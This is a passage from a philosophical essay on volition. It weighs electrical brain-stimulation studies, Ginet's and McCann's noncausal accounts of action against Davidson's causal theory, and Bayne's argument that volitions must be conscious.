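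They stimulated 299 sites and got a response at 129 of them. At 81 sites, the patient visibly moved. At six sites, in three patients, the patient felt a movement that didn't occur. At fifteen sites, in four patients, the patient felt an urge to move or a sense that a movement was coming. About half of these fifteen sites were in one woman, who reported an "urge to move right leg inward", a "need to do something with right hand" and a feeling that a hand movement "was about to occur".

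None of these is a volition in Ginet's sense. A volition is something a person does, whereas an urge comes over a person. The woman who felt that her hand was about to move was expecting a movement, as people expect a sneeze. The "need to do something" with her right hand also lacks the kind of content Ginet thinks a volition has, because it isn't directed at any particular exertion.

In *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, Triggiani, Kreiman, Mele and colleagues (2023) explain why urges aren't intentions either. They treat urges as a kind of wanting, and note that people often don't act on their urges and sometimes intend not to. If they are right, Fried's patients had neither decided nor intended to move, let alone willed to.

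*Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (2021) draws a stronger conclusion. It cites these results as evidence that stimulation can produce "conscious will", and adds that a stronger current at the same point made the corresponding muscles contract. That would suggest the urge was an early stage of an ordinary action. But Fried and colleagues found that a stronger current didn't always produce the movement the patient had felt an urge to make. It rotated the woman's shoulder at the site where she had felt an urge to move her leg, and at some other sites it produced no movement.

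These urges also seem to be rare. *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex* (Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the records of 38 patients at a London hospital. The clinicians had increased the current in steps, as Fried's team did, and asked patients after each stimulation whether they had noticed anything. Of the 452 stimulations, 250 had no effect and only two produced an urge to move without a movement.

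| Study | Patients | What the researchers counted | Urge or expectation without a required movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fried and colleagues | 13 | 299 sites | 15 (5.0%) |
| Trevisi and colleagues | 38 | 452 stimulations | 2 (0.4%) |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one study counted sites and the other counted stimulations, and Fried's figure includes feelings that a movement was coming. The gap is still large. Trevisi and colleagues mention the two urges only because "so much is made of it in the voluntary action literature". They overstate how common urges were in the earlier study by reporting them at 15 of 129 stimulated sites, when 129 was the number of sites that responded.

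Urges produced by stimulation give little support to any of the replies. They show that stimulation can affect more than the muscles, so Penfield's failures don't support the general claim that it can't affect a person's motives. But an urge to lift an elbow isn't even an impression of having willed to lift it. If a patient had given in to the urge, the lifting would have been an action on Ginet's view, because the patient would have willed it. Causal theorists could agree, since a desire would have caused the movement, but they would have to disregard where the desire came from.

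### "I moved my mouth"

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) describe the experiment that comes closest to the imaginary surgeon's in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*. They stimulated the brains of seven people who were awake during surgery. The British Psychological Society reports that they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, in three people and the premotor cortex, further forward, in the other four.

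Stimulating the right parietal cortex gave patients a strong intention and desire to move the hand, arm or foot on the opposite side. Stimulating the left made them intend to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had made these movements, although sensors detected no activity in their muscles. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients' mouths and limbs move, but the patients firmly denied having moved.

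The patients' own words are more revealing than these summaries. Yong (2009) reports in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* that they used words such as "will" and "wanting to" without prompting, and seemed to be describing something internal, not an outside force. He contrasts this with the urges in Fried's study, which he calls irrepressible. That can't be literally true, since Fried's patients felt urges without moving.

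Yet one of Desmurget's patients clearly distinguished wanting from doing. Discover's *Found a part of the brain that makes you want to move* reports that when a researcher asked the 76-year-old man whether he had moved, he said no, but that he'd had "a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth". On Ginet's view, someone who wills to roll his tongue has already done something, even if the tongue stays still, but this man reported no such act.

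Patients' reports under the stronger current are harder to interpret. A 42-year-old man exclaimed that his hand had moved, which is also what someone would say about a twitch. But a patient who had earlier felt a desire to lick his lips said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" This sounds much more like a report of having acted.

His question suggests that he hadn't willed to speak. People who will to say something normally know what they are trying to say, even if an anaesthetic stops their lips from moving. Ginet and McCann both think that willing is directed at something specific, but this patient believed he had talked and had no idea what he had said. He might have willed particular mouth movements and immediately forgotten them, but a simpler explanation is that the current gave him the belief without any willing. The lack of muscle activity also suggests that he willed nothing,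 though less strongly, because the current might have blocked a real volition from reaching his muscles.

The brain's predictions about movement may explain how this could happen. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the movement will be like. In *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness*, Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu (2010) argue that awareness of moving comes mainly from this prediction, which depends on the parietal cortex. Signals from the limb take about 70 milliseconds to arrive and then serve as a check on the prediction. If something secretly blocked a person's hand at the start of a movement, the person would still feel that they were moving it for at least that long. A strong current in the parietal cortex might set off the prediction without any command.

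This would help McCann, who needs cases in which people seem to themselves to have acted but have willed nothing. Ginet can accept the explanation too, because he already separates the feeling of a limb moving from the volition to move it. He can say that the current produced only the feeling and a belief based on it. But if the patient also had a full actish experience of speaking, Ginet has to conclude that the patient performed a mental act, and the patient's few words don't settle whether he had that experience.

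The belief that one has moved can't be a volition, because the same belief can occur with or without one. Carota and colleagues describe a patient, paralysed on one side, whose doctor asked them to clap. The patient moved the right hand as if against an invisible left hand and insisted, "Yes, I am clapping." This patient was responding to a request and had presumably willed to clap with both hands. Desmurget's patients also falsely believed they had moved, but nobody had asked them to, and they probably hadn't willed it.

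*Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions* (2020) describes something similar in people without paralysis. Patients did a hand task during awake surgery and reported aloud on their performance. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or an area that processes touch stopped the hand, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that it had stopped. They had chosen to do the task before the stimulation began, so they may well have kept willing the movements. If so, the current blocked the effects of their willing, as the strap did for the man in James's experiment, rather than producing the willing itself.

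Scientists still cite the earlier studies as if they had produced ordinary intentions. For example, *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex coincide with the subjective onset of movement intention* (2025) says that frontal and parietal stimulation elicits the same experience that comes before goal-directed actions. This may be true of wanting to move. But to match the woman who says "Thursday", a patient would have to report that they had done a particular thing at that moment, for no reason and with no urge beforehand. Fried's patients reported urges, and the patient in Desmurget's study who came closest had to ask what he had said.

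## Whether volitions can be uncaused, under control and done for reasons

### Having a reason and acting on it

The woman who says "Thursday" because of the surgeon's electrode has no reason to say it, but people do most things for reasons. The causal theory of action is popular in large part because it explains this well.

That popularity is fairly recent. In the early 1960s, many philosophers thought that reasons couldn't be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" didn't cite his decision as a cause of his kneeling. Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) did the most to overturn this consensus, and many philosophers now regard the causal view as obvious.

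For Davidson, a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude, such as wanting something or thinking it a duty, and a belief that the action would serve it. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, believes that exercise would help, and goes running every morning. He might still be running only because a neighbour he likes runs at the same hour. According to Davidson, the reason has to cause the exercise for it to be true that the man exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight, and not just that he exercised and wanted to lose weight.

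Some of Davidson's opponents thought they could explain what it is to act for a reason without appealing to causes. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm to signal a turn. Once we know that he is signalling, we understand the movement as part of a practice with rules. Davidson agrees that this helps us understand it, but points out that the driver could know that his turn is coming up and that he ought to signal, yet raise his arm for a different reason, such as to wave to a friend.

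Melden also challenged causal theorists to say which mental event causes the arm to go up. Davidson thinks the driver's noticing the turn is enough, since noticing is an event, unlike wanting to arrive safely. He suspects that philosophers overlook such events because they expect something more dramatic, like a pang of conscience or an act of will. On his view, nothing has to come between the driver's reasons and his action, so no volition is needed.

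Davidson's argument is a challenge to find another account, since he recommends the causal view "failing a satisfactory alternative". He doesn't claim that causation is enough, because a desire can cause a movement in the wrong way, as when Booth's desire to shoot makes his muscles clench. But the challenge is serious for Ginet, who came to think that free actions have no causes. On that view, if reasons could explain actions only by causing them, nobody would ever act both freely and for a reason.

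### Intention, trying and feedback

Adams and Mele argue in *The Intention/Volition Debate* that intention, trying and feedback can fill the main roles philosophers have given to volition. The relevant intentions are "proximal" ones, which are intentions to do something now, because someone who intends to raise an arm at noon tomorrow doesn't normally start trying to raise it today. In the tea example, the drinker's intention to lift the cup now would start and sustain the trying, and feedback about the cup's movement would help the drinker adjust the force.

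Ginet says that in voluntary exertion, the volition must cause the exertion through a standing mechanism that reliably matches what the body does to what the person wills. This excludes cases where the two match by chance. Adams and Mele reply that if this requirement succeeds, it can be stated just as well for proximal intentions, which makes it easy to replace volitions with intentions in Ginet's theory.

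Ginet can answer that people sometimes act without any such intention. In a passage from *On Action* quoted by Adams and Mele, he says that a voluntary exertion could occur quite spontaneously, without any distinct desire or intention even to try, and still be an action. The woman who drums her fingers through a meeting might be an example. Adams and Mele could say that she has a fleeting intention to make each tap. That would surprise her, but it would surprise her just as much to hear that she had willed each tap, so the example doesn't clearly favour Ginet.

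Adams and Mele's argument is more convincing about how the arm gets moved than about what makes moving it an action. Ginet believes in volitions partly because of what a man with a numb arm would experience if he tried to push with it, and a list of the causes of movement doesn't explain that experience. Adams and Mele also need trying to be something people do. They can say that trying is an action because an intention causes it, whereas Ginet will say it is an action because of what it is like to try. So even if intention, trying and feedback explain all the movements people make, the dispute about what makes something an action remains.

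### The glasses and the sleeping friend

Ginet's main answer to Davidson uses an example from *On Action* that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts. A woman has left her glasses in a friend's room, where he is now asleep. She wants her glasses. She also wants to wake him for company, but she wants to let him sleep because she knows he needs it. She goes in, believing that this will help her both get the glasses and wake him.

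Suppose that she goes in for the glasses and not to wake him. She had both desires and knew that going in would serve both, so something else must make only one of them her reason. Ginet thinks it is enough that:

1. before she went in, she had a desire to get her glasses; and
2. as she goes in, she remembers that desire and intends that her going in should satisfy it, or help to.

She has no similar intention about her desire to wake him, so that desire doesn't explain her going in. Ginet's conditions mention what she wanted beforehand and what she intends at the time, but don't require either to cause her action.

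Causal theorists such as Mele object that her desire for the glasses might meet both conditions and still do nothing to bring about her going in. Suppose she remembers wanting the glasses and intends that going in should get them, but only her wish to wake her friend causes her to go in. If she hadn't wanted company, she would have left the glasses until morning, so it is natural to say that they were only her excuse.

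Ginet could reply that her wish for company may have caused her to go in without being her reason, much as strong coffee might have done by making her restless. Causal theorists have to accept this possibility, since they agree that a desire can cause something in the wrong way. But the reply shows only that company might not have been her reason, not that the glasses were.

McCann also finds Ginet's conditions too weak, though he too rejects the causal theory. He points out that someone can have an intention of the kind Ginet describes and fail to carry it out. Ginet therefore needs to say that the woman carries out her intention in going in, not merely that she has it at the time. He cannot do this in the obvious way, by saying that the intention affects what she does (for example, that it leads her to feel along the bedside table instead of shaking her friend's shoulder), because that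 is a causal claim.

The conditions also require her to have an intention about one of her own desires. People who need their glasses usually just intend to get them. A four-year-old who goes upstairs to fetch a teddy bear is acting for a reason, but he probably has no intention about his desire for the bear. Ginet can allow for this because he says only that his conditions are sufficient. But he would need another noncausal account to cover the child and much of what adults do.

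Another difficulty is that people can have reasons for forming intentions. Because her friend needs sleep, the woman might intend her going in to serve only her desire for the glasses. If we explain this in Ginet's way, she must also intend that forming this intention satisfy her desire to let him sleep. We can then ask why she formed that further intention, and so on without end. A causal theorist can simply say that her desire to let him sleep caused her to form the first intention.

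Ginet has defended his account against such criticism, but Clarke argues in *Because She Wanted To* that the defence doesn't adequately address the main problems. The idle desire seems to me the most serious of them. Ginet could handle the child's case by requiring only an intention to get the bear, but any condition that leaves out what moved the woman will still allow for an idle desire.

### Putting the reason into the decision

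McCann makes the reason part of what the person decides. On his account, if the woman is aware that she wants her glasses and forms an intention to go in *for the sake of getting her glasses*, then she decides to go in for that reason. If she had decided to go in to wake her friend, she would have made a different decision, even if she had gone through the same door at the same moment.

This avoids two of Ginet's difficulties. The woman's intention is about her glasses, not about her desire for them, so even the four-year-old could have a similar intention. The woman also needs no further intention to make her deciding intentional, because McCann thinks deciding is intentional by nature. Ginet offered a similar account of decisions in 2008, according to the encyclopedia.

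But the idle desire is still a problem. Suppose the nurse decides to take the job in Leeds for the sake of working on a ward with enough staff. Her sister points out that she turned down the same job a year ago, when the ward had just as many staff, and that the only difference now is that a man she likes has moved there. Even if the nurse is sincere about what she decided, her sister could be right that she decided it because of the man.

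McCann could say that the nurse decided to go for the sake of the man and hid this from herself. That may be true of some people, but her sister's explanation doesn't depend on it. The man's move might have made the job seem more attractive even if the nurse had no aim that involved him. We would then want to know what part each consideration played in her decision, which looks like a question about causes.

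Mele raises a different objection, about decisions made for many reasons. The nurse might have decided to take the job because of the staffing, the pay, the rent, a training course, her sister's children and the nearby hills. It is hard to believe that she formed an intention to take the job for the sake of six separate things, which she might not even be able to list by Monday.

McCann could reply that she decided to take the job "for those reasons", without having each one in mind. But suppose she considered nine things in the job's favour and only six of them were reasons for which she decided. Something has to make "those reasons" refer to these six. A causal theorist can say that the six are the ones that influenced her, whether or not she remembers them. It might be difficult to find out which ones influenced her, but the causal theorist can at least say what we would be trying to find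 out.

Ginet and McCann explain what a person is aiming at better than they explain why she acts. The woman who goes in for her glasses is doing something different from a woman who goes in to wake her friend, as the difference in their intentions shows. But Davidson asked why the first woman went in, and she could have an aim that doesn't explain this. Neither noncausal account seems to me the satisfactory alternative he asked for. This doesn't show that a volition needs a cause to be an action, though, since people can also act for no reason.

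### Control over an uncaused act

O'Connor thinks that a person would not control an uncaused volition. In a 2000 book, which Botham quotes in *Free Will*, he argues that if nothing determines that a volition occurs, then the person doesn't determine it either, "and if I don't determine it, then it's not under my control".

Ginet had already replied to O'Connor in 1997. His answer, that people determine their free simple acts just by being the subject of those acts, depends on a distinction between two uses of "by". A pianist makes a C major chord sound by pressing three keys, which causes the sound. She also makes the chord sound by making C, E and G sound together. This doesn't cause the chord to sound, because the chord's sounding consists in those notes sounding together. Ginet thinks a person makes a volition occur by performing it, in this second, noncausal sense of "by", so she can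 determine that it occurs without causing it.

The example shows that not every "by" is causal. But the pianist controls the chord because she controls the notes, and she controls the notes by pressing keys. If a self-playing piano produced the same three notes, the chord wouldn't be her doing. Volition involves nothing like the keys, so we still need to know why performing a volition amounts to controlling it.

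Botham argues that Ginet can't explain how an agent controls a volition that nothing determines. Two women could each will the same upward push, with the same actish quality. The past makes the first woman's willing inevitable, while nothing determines the second woman's. Each is the subject of her willing, but Ginet says that only the second determines hers. Botham can't see how merely removing an outside influence could give the second woman a kind of control that the first lacks, since the lack of an outside influence doesn't mean that she determines her willing herself.

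Ginet could compare this to a goal in football. The referee can disallow a goal, but the ball crossing the line makes it a goal, not the referee's silence. Similarly, being the subject of an actish event might give a person control unless some earlier event takes it away. This answers Botham's point about removing an influence only if being the subject of such an event is already close to controlling it, which O'Connor doubts.

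Botham also gives a more sinister version of the unreliable electrode case. A demon, Screwtape, forces a decent person into a state of mind that makes it 99.99 per cent likely, though not inevitable, that she will do something vile. That state of mind then causes her to do it. Ginet's 1997 condition implies that she determined the act herself, which is very hard to believe.

Ginet's later view, in *Can an Indeterministic Cause Leave a Choice Up to the Agent?*, rules out both the demon and the electrode by holding that a free action has no cause. But on this view an action would also be unfree if the person's own settled desires caused it, however much she approved of them. That seems a serious drawback to excluding the demon this way.

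Ginet argues that volitions are uncaused because causes that leave the outcome open would make an action a matter of luck. Suppose a woman's reasons for staying in her job give her a 60 per cent chance of staying and a 40 per cent chance of leaving. If she stays, Ginet thinks that chance settled the matter, so it wasn't up to her. Other incompatibilists disagree. They require that people be able to do otherwise and be the ultimate source of what they do, and Justin Capes argues that an action can meet both conditions if it has causes that don't determine it.

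It is also hard to see how removing the causes would help. If the woman's staying has no cause, nothing before it settles that she stays, just as nothing did when the odds were 60 to 40. Ginet can say that her staying isn't luck, because she performs the action. But Robert Kane, who thinks that free choices can have causes that don't settle the outcome, can say the same about those choices.

Goetz, in *Libertarian Choice*, takes a stronger position than Ginet. He thinks that a choice is the exercise of a mental power and that nothing could cause one, because people are passive with respect to anything produced in them. He also drops Ginet's requirement that every mental act have a certain feel. In a passage that Botham quotes, Randolph Clarke replies that Goetz gives no argument for the claim about passivity. It seems to Clarke a good example of being active when someone's beliefs, desires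 and intention to make up her mind lead her to form an intention in the appropriate way.

Goetz's view also implies that if determinism is true, nobody has ever deliberated or concentrated, since these are mental actions. Botham finds this incredible, and McCann's account seems to have a similar consequence.

Palmer (2021), in *Free will and control*, defends the view that free actions must be uncaused. He points out that the objection about control assumes that control over an action is causal. Like McCann, he regards control as irreducible, so he can say that the lack of a cause is no evidence that a person lacks control.

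Palmer is right that the assumption needs defending, because people control their arms by willing but can't control their willing by another willing. Causal theorists think the person's desires and intentions control the willing, and O'Connor thinks the person controls it directly. If Palmer is right, we can't ask for a mechanism or a cause. That makes his position hard to refute, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular event, such as the word produced by the electrode, was under the person's control.

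Philosophers still disagree about whether volitions can be uncaused, under control and done for reasons. Palmer (2025), in a review of Kane's *The Complex Tapestry of Free Will*, lists control over undetermined actions as one of two central worries about libertarian theories. He notes that Kane counts uncaused actions among the "mysterious" forms of agency that earlier philosophers appealed to.

### Decisions that God creates

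McCann's view of control is more complicated because he also believed that God decides what everyone will decide. Rowe (1999) explains in *The Problem of Divine Sovereignty and Human Freedom* that McCann thinks a person's reasons don't fully explain a free decision, but God's decision that the person will make it does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence*, which McCann co-wrote, shows why a religious philosopher might want such a view. If God created people without settling what they would decide, he could only hope that they would use their freedom well, and creation might turn out a disaster.

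McCann denies that this makes God's decision a cause of ours, because God is outside time and so his decision doesn't come before the human one. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Creation and the Sovereignty of God*, McCann also holds that people's acts of will are part of the content of God's will, not effects of it. The review compares God to an author. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet refuses Mr Collins because she doesn't want to marry him. Jane Austen isn't one of the causes within the story, and she doesn't pressure Elizabeth.

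Herbert McCabe, another religious thinker, held a similar view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Determinism*, he thought that when people act freely, nobody and nothing else causes them to act, although he seems committed to the view that God determines everything.

Rowe thinks that even if God is outside time, McCann has to give up either God's complete control or the kind of human freedom McCann defends. Suppose a man decides to spend his winter holiday in Colorado, not New York. On McCann's view, the man's decision and God's have to match. If the man could have chosen New York, then it was up to him which decision God timelessly made, and God isn't fully in control. If it wasn't up to him, he didn't have that freedom.

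The comparison with fiction doesn't remove this difficulty, because Elizabeth could have accepted Mr Collins only if Austen had written a different book. We can call her refusal free within the story, but it is a poor model for a decision that is really open until the person makes it.

The man's decision is still uncaused in the sense that no earlier event produced it. Whether this is the sense McCann needs depends on why he thinks causes threaten action. He argued that if the nurse's intention on Sunday had caused her willing on Monday, the willing would have happened to her. Perhaps this is because something other than her act of will would have settled that she willed. If so, God's decision is at least as much of a threat as her intention, whether or not we call it a cause.

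Perhaps McCann instead objects only to one event producing another. In that case, God's decision is no threat. But then something outside the nurse can fully explain her willing while it remains her own act. A causal theorist will reasonably ask why her own intention couldn't explain it and still leave it her act. I can't find a good answer in McCann's account, although someone who doesn't share his religious beliefs could accept the rest of his theory without needing one.

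### Not caused by an intention, or not caused at all

Some of the trouble over control comes from confusing the claim that a volition is not caused by a prior intention with the claim that it is not caused by anything. The arguments for volitions as simple mental acts support the first claim much better than the second.

Someone who sees their bus pull away may silently say "Shucks!" without first intending to say it, and a nurse may decide to take a job without first intending to make that decision. But something other than an intention may still have caused these acts. Seeing the bus leave may have caused the word, and the nurse's wish for a well-staffed ward may have caused her decision.

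Ginet's central claim about action is also compatible with volitions having causes. Pains have causes, and every volition could likewise have a full set of causes in the brain and still be an action because of its actish quality. A philosopher who held this view would not have to explain how anyone controls an uncaused event, and could say that reasons explain actions by causing them, as Davidson thinks.

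McCann can compromise less than Ginet, because he thinks that willing is spontaneous by nature, while Ginet needs uncaused volitions only for his theory of freedom. But if people often act freely, Ginet needs many uncaused volitions, and the timing of ordinary actions makes this hard to accept. When the light at a crossing turns green, the people waiting start to walk within a second or two. If they walk freely, on Ginet's later view nothing caused them to will their first steps, not even seeing the light change. He can say that the green light gave them a reason to go, but the same thing happens at every crossing, and such a regular pattern is usually good evidence of a cause.

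## Whether there can be volition without experience

A woman who crosses the street while thinking about something else, as most people do, might well have nothing to say if asked what it was like to will her last three steps. Ginet thinks that she willed each step and that each willing had the actish quality, which is something a person experiences. He therefore has to say that she had experiences she didn't notice. Other philosophers would say that she willed her steps without experiencing the willing.

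### Volitions that nobody is aware of

Lawrence Davis (1979) thinks that volitions aren't part of our experience. According to *Volition*, he uses the word for a subconscious process that causes both the body's exertion and the agent's belief that he or she is acting. He infers that this process exists from what it explains.

Davis can say that the woman at the crossing had a volition, because something made her legs move and made her believe that she was walking, as she would say if asked. But he can't use Ginet's main reason for believing in volitions, which is that people can notice them when an arm goes numb. If a volition is just whatever does a certain causal job, Adams and Mele can reply that an intention to act now already does that job. Davis also defines volitions by their effects, whereas Ginet and McCann look within the volition itself for what makes it an action.

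David Rosenthal would allow unconscious volitions for a more general reason. Bayne (2024) explains in *Against Unconscious Volition* that Rosenthal thinks a mental state is conscious only when the person has a further thought about being in it. Any state could occur without that thought, so no state is essentially conscious, and a volition could begin unconsciously and become conscious a moment later.

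Whether a mental state is conscious may also make little difference to what it does. Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, argues that thoughts and desires have their effects because of their content. A hungry man who believes there is bread in the kitchen goes there because of what his desire and belief are about. Rosenthal thinks the desire and belief would fit together just as rationally if the man weren't aware of having them.

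Bayne doubts the starting point of this theory. People may be conscious of their conscious states only in the sense that they smile their smiles. A smile and the smiling of it are the same thing, and likewise a conscious volition needn't involve a separate thought about it. Ginet would agree, since he takes the actish quality to be the way a volition occurs.

Mele holds that intentions to act now, which have much the same function as volitions, needn't be conscious either. He and Rosenthal appeal to Libet's finding that brain activity starts to build up about 350 milliseconds before the moment when people say they decided to move. Bayne replies that this activity may be only an urge, or no mental state of the person at all.

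Scientific American's *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought* describes Peter Carruthers's view that conscious thought, judgement and volition are all illusions. Suppose a man silently says to himself, "I'll ring her now." He is conscious of the words, but Carruthers argues in *The illusion of conscious will* (2007) that such words lead to action only through further processes that aren't conscious. On this view, the words aren't the decision, because a decision would have settled the matter by itself.

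Carruthers's argument threatens McCann's account of deciding more than it threatens Ginet's account of silent speech. The man still silently said the words, and his saying them could still have the actish quality. But if Carruthers is right, the nurse who took the job in Leeds wasn't conscious of her decision, only of words or images that went with it. McCann could still hold that she meant to decide as she did, if meaning to decide doesn't have to be conscious.

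### Bayne's three premises

Bayne thinks that all these philosophers are wrong to allow unconscious volitions. He uses "volition" more broadly than Ginet does, for whatever mental representation starts and guides an action, so on his view a volition can be directed at pouring a cup of tea as well as at moving an arm. He argues as follows:

1. Volition belongs to the whole person, not just to some part of the person.
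2. Whatever belongs to the whole person must be able to contribute to "central coordinating agency".
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to central coordinating agency.

It follows that unconscious volitions are impossible.

Bayne considers the first premise self-evident. Someone who decides to walk along a beach has done something, but systems in her brain do the calculations that steer her feet between the boulders. A volition, like the decision, is the person's own doing. Ginet and McCann would certainly agree, since they think willing is the most basic thing a person does.

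The second premise gives a test for what belongs to the whole person. Bayne takes the idea of central coordinating agency from the philosopher Ian Phillips. It is, roughly, a person's capacity to guide what they do in light of everything they want, believe and intend. Philosophers sometimes say instead that a state belongs to the whole person if it is conscious, but Bayne can't use that test here without assuming what he is trying to prove.

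Most of the dispute is over the third premise, which Bayne supports with evidence about perception. An image that people don't consciously see can speed up or slow down their thinking, but they have to see it consciously to weigh what it shows against their other beliefs and plans. Bayne thinks the same is true of volition.

Bayne also discusses a father who normally drops his son at kindergarten but one day has to take him to work. Preoccupied, the father parks and walks to his office, leaving the boy asleep in the hot car. He knows where his son is and intends to look after him, but neither the knowledge nor the intention comes to mind when he needs it. Bayne takes this as further evidence that consciousness makes information available to guide action.

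The example gives Bayne less support than it seems to, because the father's intention never became active, either consciously or unconsciously. To support Bayne, we would need a case in which an active intention failed to guide what the person did because it was unconscious.

### Human brains and other minds

Bayne concludes that unconscious volitions are impossible, but his evidence for the third premise comes from human beings. At most, it shows that human brains use consciousness to make information widely available. Human blood carries oxygen to the muscles, but insects deliver it through air tubes. Similarly, some other kind of mind might coordinate its beliefs, plans and actions without any experience.

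Bayne notes that volition might have to be conscious in some kinds of mind even if it could be unconscious in others. If the third premise is true only of minds like ours, his argument shows only that volitions are conscious in such minds. Some philosophers would make the premise true of every possible agent by defining consciousness as this sort of availability. Bayne doesn't do this, because by "consciousness" he means experience, and either might occur without the other.

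Tyler Burge also links the whole person to central coordination. According to Phillips and Block, in *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, he holds that a representation typically belongs to the individual if its content is available to central coordinating agency, but denies that it must be conscious. Burge could therefore accept something like Bayne's second premise and reject the third.

The third premise may not be true even of human beings. In *Unconscious Perception and Central Coordinating Agency*, Shepherd and Mylopoulos propose that a representation is available to central coordination if it can help the agent control what they do, partly because it is sensitive to the agent's intentions and other guiding states, or because those states are sensitive to it. They argue that some unconscious representations meet this condition.

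In one of their examples, people pointed at a target that sometimes jumped while their hand was moving. The experimenters told one group to follow the target and the other to stop. Some people in the second group followed it anyway, apparently before they could prevent themselves. But only 9 per cent of the second group's movements showed such a correction, compared with 30 per cent in the first group. If the quick corrections were a mere reflex, it is hard to see why the instructions made such a difference.

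In another experiment, when a circle appeared on one side of a screen, participants had to look at the matching place on the other side. They failed to report about 60 per cent of their errors, but quickly corrected 89 per cent of these unreported errors. Shepherd and Mylopoulos conclude that people can register a mistake and use this to correct it without being aware of it.

Bayne could reply that these states are perceptions of movement or error, not volitions, and that they contribute to central coordination only indirectly. He does say that unconscious representations can't contribute *directly*. But Shepherd and Mylopoulos see no special reason to require directness, and Bayne would need to explain what directness is without simply equating it with consciousness.

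On the evidence, Bayne's premise is most plausible for the information people use when they weigh up what to do, and less plausible for the quick adjustments they make during a movement. Ginet's volitions do nothing but make such adjustments, so Bayne's argument is weakest for them.

Bayne's argument from perception to volition needs more support, too. Rosenthal deliberately leaves perception out of his argument that content accounts for what thoughts and desires do, so he could accept what Bayne says about perception. The question is then whether willing is more like seeing or more like thinking. McCann treats willing as a kind of thought, which makes it harder for him to use Bayne's argument.

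### Pacing without noticing

People pace about a room while lost in thought, or doodle during a phone call. These are actions, but people may seem to perform them without any experience of acting. Bayne denies that such movements are reflexes, because they are sensitive to what the person knows. For example, someone pacing would stop at once if they noticed a venomous snake in the corner.

He thinks people have a background awareness of pacing even when they pay it no attention. Ginet agrees. When he walks along on a fine day, he doesn't attend to his legs, yet he thinks his experience of even these movements is "colored with the sense of my making them happen".

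In *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, Shepherd reports that he often has an experience of trying to walk, which he describes as one of directing effort towards his steps. But on a long walk, when his attention is elsewhere, his legs sometimes seem to him to move more or less by themselves. He thinks this is because the experience of trying is absent, not just unnoticed.

This isn't a straightforward counterexample to Ginet. Shepherd describes an experience of directing effort towards carrying out an intention, and Ginet thinks a volition needn't involve any intention or special sense of effort. Shepherd might therefore lack that experience and still have the actish quality. But his legs seem to him to move by themselves, which is hard to reconcile with its seeming to him as if he makes them move.

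If Shepherd's description is accurate, Ginet has to say that Shepherd didn't will those steps. Ginet might add that Shepherd started walking voluntarily and that his legs then kept moving without any further volition. But the later steps aren't much like a knee jerk, since Shepherd could lengthen them, change direction or stop whenever he liked. The reply also conflicts with Ginet's own view that even practised movements involve willing.

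In his example of the snake, Bayne first decides that pacing is an action because the person would stop for a good reason, and then argues that there must be some background experience of it. Most people would classify pacing in the same way, without first asking whether it had a faint feel. So even if Ginet is right that pacing always has one, this may not be what makes it an action.

### Pianists and typists

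Experts are sometimes said to perform best when they are least aware of what they are doing. If a pianist absorbed in her playing has no experience of willing each key press, her playing would seem to involve unconscious volitions. Bayne points out that, unlike patients with an anarchic hand, she still knows what she is doing without having to check.

He suggests that practice changes what a person wills. A beginner wills to move one finger and then another, while an expert wills to play the whole scale. The expert is conscious of this larger volition, and the instructions to her individual fingers become part of the process that carries it out and no longer count as volitions.

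Ginet can't say this, because he holds that nobody can will a whole scale at once. He has to say that the pianist wills each finger press and that each of these volitions has the actish quality. This makes expert performance a much harder case for Ginet than for Bayne.

Bayne's suggestion has its own problem, because it could let him dismiss every counterexample by redescribing it. Whenever an expert isn't conscious of some instruction to her fingers, he can say that the instruction doesn't belong to her as a whole person. To avoid this, he needs to apply his test of central coordination before asking about experience. A pianist who can soften a single note in response to a cough from the audience seems to control that note herself, whether or not she experiences willing it.

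Shepherd and Mylopoulos describe an experiment on skilled typing that makes it harder still to separate the expert from her machinery. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump asked skilled typists to type 600 words each. They got about 92 per cent of the words right, but the screen sometimes corrected their mistakes and sometimes inserted errors they hadn't made.

The typists slowed down after their own mistakes, even when these were corrected on the screen. They didn't slow down after mistakes that appeared only on the screen. Yet when asked what had happened, they couldn't tell words they had typed correctly from words corrected on the screen. Something in them seems to have registered the mistakes and changed how they typed, although they weren't aware of having made them.

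This doesn't show that the typists willed anything unconsciously, since they were conscious of typing, and registering a mistake isn't the same as willing a keystroke. But Shepherd and Mylopoulos argue that the registering belongs to the typist and not just to some subsystem, because it leads to changes that generally help people do what they are trying to do, such as slowing down and paying more attention. If so, an unconscious state can belong to the whole person, and Bayne needs some other reason for thinking that an unconscious volition can't.

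### What the anarchic hand is missing

The movements that patients with an anarchic hand disown can be quite complicated. Bayne describes hands that grasp doorknobs, turn the steering wheel of a car the patient is driving, or lift a cup of tea that the patient knows is too hot to drink. Patients complain that the hand "has a mind of its own" or "will not do what I want it to do", and try to restrain it with the other hand.

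In these patients, the sight or touch of an object sets the hand moving, regardless of what the patient wants or knows. If whatever starts and guides a purposeful movement is a volition, these patients have unconscious volitions. Bayne concludes instead that a volition must do more than start and guide movement.

Bayne contrasts the anarchic hand with giving in to temptation. A man who has resolved to avoid sugar may still reach for a doughnut, but he would not if somebody told him it was poisoned or offered him a million dollars to resist. As far as Bayne knows, neither the warning nor the money would affect an anarchic hand, and the patient could stop it only by something like sitting on it.

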